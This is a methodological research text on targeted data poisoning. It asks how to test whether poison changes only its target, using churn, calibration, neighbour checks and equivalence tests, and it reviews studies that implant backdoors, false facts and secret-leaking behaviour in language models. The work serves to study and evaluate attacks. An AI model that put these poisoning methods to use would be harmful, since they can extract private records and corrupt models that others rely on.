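| Confusion | 95% → 98% | 20% → 85% | 5% | The true label now depends on the record, but the poison rarely implants the chosen label. |
| Replacement | 25% → 96% | 97% → 99% | 1% | The added points supply the true label, so self-influence falls from 0.71 to 0.02. |

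The "both effects" result would most clearly show that poison can make a network memorise the target's true label in Feldman's sense. It would also mean that developers who trained on the target would see the correct label in 90% of models and might not notice the attack, while those who didn't would usually get the adversary's label.

If both effects appear in the pool but not when the target is tested alone, other targets' poison contributed to them, so the result is not evidence about an attack on one example. If the labels don't change but LiRA identifies members more reliably with poison than without it, only the membership claim holds.

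The experimenter should report a negative result with its interval. Suppose the average change in self-influence among typical targets is 0.02 at the best dose, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.08, and the positive controls worked. The experiment would then have ruled out an average increase above 0.08 from mislabelled copies in that network and training procedure. A few targets could still change much more, so the experimenter should publish the results for each target as well as the averages.

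## Checking that nothing else changed

A poison aimed at one example should not change the model's other answers. Xu and colleagues include this in their definition of a targeted attack, but their experiments measure only the effect on the targets. Several other attack papers compare test accuracy with and without the poison, but this can miss many changes.

### What test accuracy misses

Suppose the target is a CIFAR-10 test image, and the poison makes the model misclassify it and the twenty test images most like it. Test accuracy falls by only 0.21 percentage points. Two clean runs typically differ by about as much, because Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 points for one run implies a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the difference between two.

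The test set is also a sample of possible pictures, so a model's test score only estimates its accuracy on new ones. For a model that is right on 92% of 10,000 test pictures, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000), or 0.27 percentage points. This error matters less when comparing two models on the same test set, because both are tested on the same easy and hard pictures.

Training many models reduces the noise. With 196 clean and 196 poisoned models, the difference between the two average accuracies has a standard error of 0.015 points, so a fall of 0.2 points would be obvious. But the average still can't show which images changed, and gains on some images can cancel out losses on others.

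Compressing a language model to save memory can change many of its answers without changing its accuracy, because answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that answers changed in both directions even when accuracy stayed similar. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports 1,707 comparisons, including 145 in which accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, with 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, correctly gave a p-value of 1 because the two models were equally accurate. Poisoning may change fewer answers than compression does, but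 comparing accuracy would still miss changes that cancel out.

### Counting changed predictions

Churn is the share of inputs to which two models give different labels. The models' accuracies limit it only loosely. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), models with accuracies of 90% and 91% can disagree on from 1% to 19% of inputs.

Clean models also disagree with each other. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 several times, with an accuracy of about 91.7%. Any two runs disagreed on about 8% of the test images, or about 800 images. A poison that flipped only the target and twenty neighbours would add at most 21 to that count. The baseline also varies between tasks. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that,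 on nine chemistry datasets, models trained on different random samples of the same data disagreed on 8% to 22% of predictions.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compares language models trained on false and true statements. To allow for differences that arise without poisoning, it takes the rate of a given change between a clean and a poisoned model, such as from a correct to an incorrect answer, and subtracts the average rate of the same change between two clean models.

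For total churn, subtracting only the clean disagreement can hide a real effect. Suppose clean models label a picture correctly half the time, and poisoned models always do. Two clean models disagree on it 50% of the time, and so do a clean and a poisoned model, so the difference is zero. Subtracting the disagreement among poisoned models as well solves this:

excess churn = churn(clean, poisoned) − ½ × [churn(clean, clean) + churn(poisoned, poisoned)]

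For the picture in the example, this is 0.5 − ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25. In general, for a single input, it equals

½ × Σ (pᶜ − qᶜ)², summed over all labels c

where pᶜ and qᶜ are the probabilities that clean and poisoned models give the label c. It is therefore zero only if the poison leaves every probability unchanged. The experimenter should average over many pairs of separately trained models, and compare the result with the excess churn from an equal number of harmless extra pictures.

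#### Pairs of runs with the same seed

Another option is to train a clean model and a poisoned model with the same seed. If the computation is exactly repeatable, the poison must have caused any difference between them. But adding a harmless picture instead of the poison might have caused just as large a difference.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one weight of a network by the smallest amount the computer could represent and kept everything else the same. After three epochs, one network's accuracy was 41% and the other's 31%. By the end of training, changes this small caused nearly as much variation between runs as all the usual sources of randomness combined. Each pair of clean and poisoned runs therefore needs a third run with the same seed but harmless pictures in place of the poison.

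Studies disagree on how much pairing reduces noise. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that starting from the same parameters reduced churn from 8.0% to 5.7%, whereas Summers and Dinneen found almost no reduction. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues also kept the order of examples the same, runs on GPUs still disagreed on 3.7% of images, while runs on CPUs agreed on all of them. Pairing should help more in fine-tuning, because Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, though stability varied greatly between tasks.

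### Spread to similar inputs

Research on subpopulation poisoning, which targets a whole group of similar inputs, suggests looking for side effects among inputs that resemble the chosen example. Jagielski and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters and added mislabelled images from one cluster at a time. They used a pre-trained network and retrained all its layers. When they added as many mislabelled images as the cluster had members, the error rate rose by an average of 62 percentage points in the five worst-affected clusters and by 1.3 points on all other images.

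The second figure is small but applies to far more images. The five clusters averaged 181 of the 25,000 images, which would be about 72 test images if they were equally common in the test set. The poison would then have caused about 45 extra errors inside the cluster and about 130 outside it. Some of the 130 may come from variation between runs, but an attack that lowers accuracy only slightly outside the target group can still cause most of its errors there.

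Jagielski and colleagues found that clusters formed from a network's internal representation were easier to damage than clusters formed from raw pixels. In a small network, damage to the five worst-hit clusters averaged 32.7 points when the clusters were formed from the last layer's representation, compared with 18.7 for pixels. Inputs that the network represents similarly seem to change together.

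In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) instead defined groups by human annotations, such as the topic of an internet comment. They flipped two thirds of a group's training labels and measured how much accuracy fell on new members of the group. The table gives the average fall for two language models that classify comments as toxic or not.

| Comments in the group | Smallest model (BERT Tiny) | Larger model (BERT Medium) |
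|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 1 point | 13 points |
| 200 to 5,000 | 27 points | 61 points |
| Over 5,000 | 84 points | 83 points |

The wrong labels hardly spread within small groups, which is encouraging for an adversary who wants to affect a single example. But Jagielski and colleagues did serious damage to clusters of fewer than 200 images. One likely reason for the difference is that comments with the same annotation may have little else in common, whereas the network represents the images in a cluster similarly. The results for medium-sized groups also suggest that larger models can spread a wrong label further, so greater capacity to memorise doesn't guarantee a more selective poison.

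Gupta and colleagues also define a learner as δ-local if its distribution of answers on any training example differs by at most δ from its distribution over the example's whole subpopulation. The difference here is the same quantity as the shift defined earlier. If poison shifts the answers on a target by s, this definition implies that

average shift over the subpopulation ≥ s − 2δ

The 2δ allows for one gap of up to δ before the poisoning and another after it. With s = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the average shift over similar inputs is at least 0.7. A poison can be selective only if the model treats the target differently from similar inputs, as a model that memorises the target would.

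### Checks close to the target

The experimenter should therefore choose the target's neighbours before seeing any results, using representations from a clean network that isn't part of the experiment. The next table shows why a smaller group gives a clearer signal. It assumes that the poison makes a model misclassify twenty test images that clean models get right, and that all twenty are in the target's class and among its 100 nearest neighbours.

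| Test images | Fall in accuracy | Typical difference between two clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.21 points |
| The target's class (1,000) | 2 points | 0.67 points |
| The 100 nearest neighbours | 20 points | 2.1 points |

The last column comes from a formula that Jordan tested. If a model's errors on different images are independent, and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the variance of accuracy on n images is

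(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For networks trained for 64 epochs, this predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. For networks trained for four epochs, it predicted 0.22, but Jordan measured 0.56. An experimenter who trains only briefly should therefore measure the spread for each group directly. The neighbours may also vary more between runs than average images do.

Copies of a ship labelled "frog" may make the model more likely to answer "frog" for other pictures too. Accuracy on frogs may then stay the same or even rise, so the experimenter should also count how many pictures from other classes the model labels "frog".

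#### Calibration

Poison may change a model's confidence without changing its labels. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and so on for other levels. To measure this, an analysis program can sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

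Average confidence, like overall accuracy, can hide a change that affects only a few images. If confidence on twenty neighbours drops from 99% to 60% but the model still labels them correctly, average confidence over the test set falls by only 0.08 percentage points. It is better to compare confidence image by image, especially among the neighbours, and to use the difference between clean runs as a baseline.

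#### Other training records

To test the self-influence claim, the experimenter also has to check whether the poison changes the self-influence of other training records. Tramèr and colleagues found that membership inference on untargeted records was no more successful after poisoning, but a change in a few of the target's neighbours might not show up in an average over many records.

The crossed design can measure this without extra models when the experimenter tests a target alone. The training program could include each of the target's 20 nearest training pictures, and each of 20 random ones, in the training sets of a random half of the models. Each arm has 392 models, so about 196 would train on any given picture and 196 would not. The standard error of the change in one picture's self-influence would be at most 0.07, and the average over 20 pictures would be more precise. However, each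 training set would lack about ten of the target's nearest neighbours, which could make the target less typical. A separate set of models would avoid this.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the poison has no effect. If the result isn't significant, the effect may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. Training very few models could therefore lead to a finding of "no significant loss of accuracy" even if the poison did reduce accuracy.

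Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a nine-billion-parameter language model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones, then tested both on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The copy trained on false statements scored 0.31 points lower, with a p-value of 0.266 and a 95% interval from −0.855 to +0.235. The difference isn't significant, but the interval includes losses of up to about 120 correct answers.

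An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing changed, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the true change is at least as large as a chosen margin. The experimenter sets this margin in advance as the largest change that would be too small to matter. To conclude that any change is negligible, the experimenter must reject both an increase and a decrease of at least that size. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

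For Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, the 90% interval runs from about −0.77 to +0.15 points. Someone who had set a margin of one point beforehand could conclude that the models were equivalent on this benchmark, but with a margin of half a point they could not. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval would invalidate the test, because they could always pick one wide enough to pass. The result would apply only to these two models, because the interval doesn't include variation between training runs.

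The next table shows the test applied to average accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a margin of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs.

| Models per group | Observed change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.28 to +0.08 | No | No |
| 196 | −0.02 | −0.045 to +0.005 | No | Yes |
| 196 | −0.04 | −0.065 to −0.015 | Yes | Yes |
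| 196 | −0.15 | −0.175 to −0.125 | Yes | No |

The first row is inconclusive, although a paper might report it as "no significant difference". In the third row, the poison has a real effect that is smaller than the margin.

A margin of 0.1 points allows ten extra errors, which could all be on the target's nearest neighbours. The neighbours therefore need their own margin, for example two points, or two images in 100, and so does excess churn. If the experimenter requires every measure to pass, each test can use the 5% level without a correction for multiple testing, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim that nothing else changed.

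### The accuracy cost of one target

In Tramèr and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, so the error rate rose by half, from 8% to 12%. They describe this fall in accuracy as minimal, but they treat a similar fall caused by their loss-clipping defence as a serious drawback.

Neither description applies to an attack on one target, because each model was trained on poison for 250 targets. With 16 copies per target, the 4,000 mislabelled pictures made up about 14% of each model's training data. Dividing the four-point fall by 250 gives 0.016 points per target, or between one and two test images, but this assumes damage grows in proportion to the amount of poison.

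Other assumptions give very different answers. If damage grew with the square of the amount of poison, as in Halder and colleagues' smooth theory, one target would lower accuracy by 0.00006 percentage points, far less than one test image. If damage grew with the amount of poison raised to the power 0.6, as in one of their models of heavy-tailed data, one target would lower accuracy by about 0.15 points, or 15 images. Both theoretical results are about loss, not accuracy, so these figures only illustrate how little we can infer about a single target from the 250-target experiment.

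Testing one target alone would narrow this down. With 196 clean and 196 poisoned models, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.04-point fall in accuracy. That is enough to detect 15 more misclassified images, but not one or two. Detecting a fall of 0.016 points would take about 1,400 models per group, and training all of them with Jordan's fastest program would take two and a half hours.

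### Side effects in recent experiments

The measured harm also depends on which model is used for comparison. Tian and Rizoiu's model trained on false statements about capitals scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU than the original model, but only 0.31 points lower than a matched model trained on true ones, so most of the loss came from the additional training itself. Comparing only with the original model would have made the false statements appear about 14 times as damaging.

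The same caution applies to results for individual subjects. The model trained on false capitals scored lower than the original model in 49 subjects, five of them by at least ten points. Four of those five also fell by at least ten points when Tian and Rizoiu trained the model on an unrelated falsehood about the spleen. The fifth, Global Facts, fell by 12 points after the capitals training and by two after the spleen training. The larger drop after the capitals training may be a side effect on related knowledge, but a single comparison is weak evidence for that.

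Tian and Rizoiu also found errors that the false statements didn't contain. In a game, a fixed program used a model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, training on false capitals lowered the share of correct picks by 26.4 percentage points compared with truthful training, but raised the share of picks of the false capital by only 10.3 points. The other 16 points went to cities that the false statements had not named as that country's capital. Counting only the implanted answer would have missed more than half of the damage.

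Multiple-choice questions can also miss changes in how a model writes. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), language models trained further on false statements kept giving the false answer even when the surrounding text broke down. One model repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. A selectivity test for language models therefore has to include free-form answers on unrelated topics and compare them with answers from models given the same amount of training on true statements.

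## The same question for language models

A language model has no fixed list of labels. It gives every possible next token a probability and writes text by picking one token after another. The target is therefore a pair, a prompt x and a continuation s, and the probability that the model continues x with s is a product:

P(s | x) = P(first token of s | x) × P(second token of s | x and the first token) × …

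This, averaged over random seeds, replaces the probability of a label. Long strings are harder to get right than short ones. If a model writes a nine-digit number one digit at a time and gives each correct digit a probability of 90%, it produces the whole number only 39% of the time.

For a language model, what counts as the "label" depends on what the model is meant to memorise. The closest equivalent is the exact continuation of an exact prompt. If the target is a fact, the model can state it in many ways, so the experimenter has to ask several differently worded questions and decide beforehand which answers count. If the target is a secret string, such as a phone number that appears in only one record, a model that hasn't trained on that record can only guess it.

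That last property makes self-influence easy to measure. The experimenter draws a six-digit secret at random, and the adversary makes the poison without knowing it. For models trained without the record, the probabilities of the million possible numbers add up to at most 1, so the secret's average probability is at most one in a million, whatever the poison contains. Self-influence is then almost exactly the probability that models trained on the record give the secret. Models trained without the record already get the secret wrong, which the adversary had to bring about with an ordinary picture, so the adversary's task is now to make models trained on the record get it right.

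### Canaries and exposure

Researchers who study language models often use random strings as canaries, the test examples that an auditor plants in the training data. To see how much a model reveals about a canary, they rank every value it could have had, from the most to the least likely according to the model, and compute

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

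A six-digit number has a million possible values, so the true number's exposure ranges from 0 bits if it ranks last to log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93 bits if it ranks first. At rank 9,018 the exposure is 19.93 − log₂(9,018) = 6.79 bits, and at rank 230 it is 19.93 − log₂(230) = 12.08 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed to reach the true number. The baseline for comparison is about 1.44 bits, because that is the average exposure under a random ranking.

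Tramèr and colleagues measured exposure in an early text version of their poisoning experiment. They trained small GPT-2 models on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text with added canaries. Each canary was a six-digit number after a 125-token passage. Ranking the numbers by the model's loss alone gave an average exposure of only 3.1 bits, because models assign high probability to numbers such as 123456 whether or not they have trained on them. Correcting for this with shadow models raised the average to 7.4 bits.

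The poison repeated the same passage with a different ending, the textual equivalent of mislabelled copies. Adding 64 copies, or 0.3% of the data, raised average exposure to 9.2 bits. When the adversary could also choose an unusual passage to precede the secret, exposure reached 11.4 bits and the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. Much of that improvement therefore depended on the adversary controlling part of the victim's own record.

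This is good evidence for a broader form of the membership claim, in which the guesser must work out which of a million records the model trained on, but it is weak evidence for the self-influence claim. A secret at rank 230 is not the model's top answer, and after training on 64 copies with the wrong ending, the model would probably produce that ending instead. The ship picture had the same problem.

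### Making a model reproduce a secret

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) tried to make models produce the secret itself. Their adversary knows the format of a record, such as a person's name followed by an identification number, but not the number. In the version that uses only poisoned data, the adversary adapts gradient matching to text so that training on the poison makes wrong numbers less likely. Training on the victim's own record then makes the right number more likely. Other versions alter the loss function or take over one participant in shared training, which goes beyond data poisoning.

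In a test with one target, 100 poison texts raised GPT-2 Small's probability for a nine-digit number from 0.003 to 0.44. Al Mamun and colleagues also attacked 100 secrets in each of nine models. For five of these models, the table shows the share of secrets to which the model gave a probability above 50% and its average score on six general benchmarks.

| Model | Secrets above 50%, clean | Secrets above 50%, poisoned | Benchmarks, clean | Benchmarks, poisoned |
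|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 0% | 54% | 36.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 76% | 43.5 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 100% | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 61.8 | 59.8 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 98% | 64.0 | 62.5 |

These results support the self-influence claim more directly than Chameleon's image results do, because most of the secrets passed Feldman's example threshold of 0.5 in the poisoned models. Al Mamun and colleagues did not train poisoned models without the secrets, but those models should do no better than chance on random secrets, provided the poison contains no information about them. The paper's formal definition draws the wrong numbers from a "neighborhood" of the true one. An adversary who doesn't know the secret could do this only if the neighbourhood included every possible number. The paper's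 worked example does use random numbers.

The amount of poison mattered, as it did for images. With 50 poison texts, the probability of the single target was only 0.09, and 500 or 1,000 texts worked less well than 100. The clean baseline also varied between experiments, with probabilities of 0.07, 0.003 and 0.002 for the same number and the same kind of model. The poisoning effect is much larger than these differences, but a smaller effect could easily be due to chance variation between training runs.

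The evidence on selectivity is weaker. Poisoning 100 secrets with 100 texts each takes 10,000 texts. The Llama models' clean fine-tuning data had about 51,000 records, so poison would have made up about a sixth of the total. Average benchmark scores changed by no more than two points, but Llama 2 13B lost five points on one set of science questions and GPT-2 Medium gained almost five on the same set. General benchmarks also can't show whether the poison affected other people's records in the same format.

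Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that differential privacy, as developers currently use it, does not stop the attack. It stopped models from producing the secret, but a second method, which compares the model's loss on many candidate numbers, ranked the secret first in some of them. In those models, however, the noise was so low that ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the secret scored below the average decoy. The experiment therefore shows that training with too little noise fails to protect the secret, which is consistent with the theory.

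#### Leaking many records at once

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an adversary who wants to recover as many of the other contributors' training questions as possible, rather than a particular one. The poison is a set of ordinary-looking exchanges that teach the model to write out a question when someone asks for one on a given topic. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,040 clean records of mathematics or coding problems, plus 50, 100 or 200 poison records.

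With 50 poison records, the share of training questions that the adversary could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on one dataset. On the other dataset, it rose from 1.90% to 5.85% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 1.19% to 0.84% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model. Mistral Nemo 12B had the largest relative increase with 50 poison records, from 1.21% to 5.97%, also on the second dataset.

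Performance on held-out problems changed little. The models predicted the correct responses about as well as before, although in three of 16 comparisons the textual overlap between their own responses and the correct ones fell by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Training only on the responses, not the questions, partly protected against poisoning. For the smaller Qwen2.5 model on the first dataset, it cut recovery from 6.48% to 1.70%.

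This affects the membership claim, because a reproduced question is evidence that the model trained on it. But a model that learned from the poison to write typical competition problems might also produce close matches to problems it never trained on. Comparisons with the original model and with one fine-tuned without poison can't rule this out, because neither learned to write questions this way. A better baseline would be how often the poisoned model reproduces held-out questions from the same source.

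### Implanting a continuation that is not in the data

The most controlled text experiment on the implanting claim is in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025). Its method is meant to let a dataset's owner detect whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short random response, then uses gradient matching to write poison texts that teach the model this response to the prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data as a sequence.

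They trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. They measured success by checking whether each token of the response was among the model's most likely next tokens, up to the top 20. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token is in the top 20 about 0.04% of the time. With four secrets of five tokens each, the largest model's result had a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. If the test used the top 20, about 17 of the 20 secret tokens were in it.

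Such a small p-value shows that the poison had an effect, but not that the secret response became the model's usual answer, since a token ranked twentieth rarely appears in the output. In one of the paper's examples, the model did produce the secret response to the secret prompt, but not to ordinary prompts, random characters or other random tokens. Some benchmark scores rose and others fell, with the largest drop being 2.4 points. The poison was easy to find because a standard text-quality filter flagged all of it.

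A prompt of random tokens is an unusually easy target because no clean text contradicts the implanted response. The same is true of a backdoor trigger, so *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, is limited evidence about a single target. Across 72 models, with three seeds for each setting, they found that 250 poison documents were enough at every model size tested. In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poison examples, even when they increased the clean data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Furukawa and Oprea likewise found that 100 poison records worked about as well with 10,000 clean records as with 2,500.

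Souly and colleagues also measured how often the model behaves normally when the prompt contains a string similar but not identical to the trigger. This near-trigger accuracy stayed high. A similar measure would be useful in a selectivity test, because side effects are most likely on inputs that resemble the target.

### Changing a fact

Poison that contradicts a real-world fact usually has to compete with a true answer the model has already learned from many texts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and measured how often the model accepted them. The rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Even at the highest dose, the model did not usually accept the false facts, and going from 100 to 500 documents added only four percentage points. Measuring the effect of the poison would require subtracting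 the rate for a model that had not trained on the documents.

Several medical studies report that models learned false information without their benchmark scores falling. The best known is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber and colleagues. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the researchers replaced or added to training text so that 0.001% of it was medical misinformation. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, and scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

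*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports similar benchmark scores for GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean and on poisoned examples, but some of the differences are too large to call similar. After training on vaccine examples, the poisoned model scored 69.88% on one benchmark and the clean one 73.58%, with standard errors of about 0.7 points each. The gap of 3.7 points is nearly four times its standard error. After training on drug examples, the gap on another benchmark was 6.5 points, about three standard errors. Differences between training runs might explain part of these gaps, but the figures don't support a claim that nothing else changed.

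*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports inserting false biomedical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's parameters directly, rather than poisoning its training data, while preserving performance on other biomedical tasks. It tested the method on 1,025 facts. So some parameter settings make a model give a false answer without broadly damaging it. This doesn't show that an adversary who controls only some of the training data can steer ordinary training to such settings. The data-poisoning studies above don't show it either, because they implant dozens of facts or distort a whole topic.

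### What carries over from the image experiment

The crossed design, which trains models with and without the record and with and without the poison, also works for text. So do the rules about choosing targets and doses in advance and giving control models the same amount of harmless extra training. The main obstacle is computing time. Bouaziz and colleagues needed 8 processor-hours to train each 135-million-parameter model and 128 for each 1.4-billion-parameter model. The 784 models that the image experiment needs for one target would take about 6,300 processor-hours at the smaller size and 100,000 at the larger, compared with three and a half hours on CIFAR-10.

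Fine-tuning is therefore the feasible setting for the test. The experimenter starts every run from the same pretrained model and varies only a few thousand fine-tuning records. The experimenter can test many canaries in each model, choosing independently for each canary which models get its record and which get its poison, as with the pool of image targets.

Near-duplicates are a bigger problem for language models than in CIFAR-10, because web text is full of quotations and paraphrases, and few developers publish all their training data. If a model learned a fact in pretraining, leaving the record that contains it out of the fine-tuning data doesn't remove the fact from the model. Near-duplicates also lower a record's self-influence, so a negative result for a well-known fact would be weak evidence that the poison doesn't work.

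The experimenter could avoid this by making up people, giving each a random code, and searching the fine-tuning data to confirm that neither the name nor the code appears elsewhere. For the self-influence claim, the main comparison is then between models trained on the record with poison and models trained on the record without it. Models trained without the record are mostly a check. If they output the code more often than chance, information about it has leaked into the poison or the other data.

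Real facts are better suited to testing the implanting claim. The experimenter would plant documents that contradict one fact, train control models on an equal number of true documents, and ask about the fact in wordings that none of the documents contain. They would test selectivity by asking the same questions about similar people or places, much as near-trigger accuracy tests similar strings, and by comparing the models' free-form answers on unrelated topics.

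A positive result would apply to poison in the fine-tuning data, but it might not extend to poison in the pretraining data, which has to survive all the training that follows. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.
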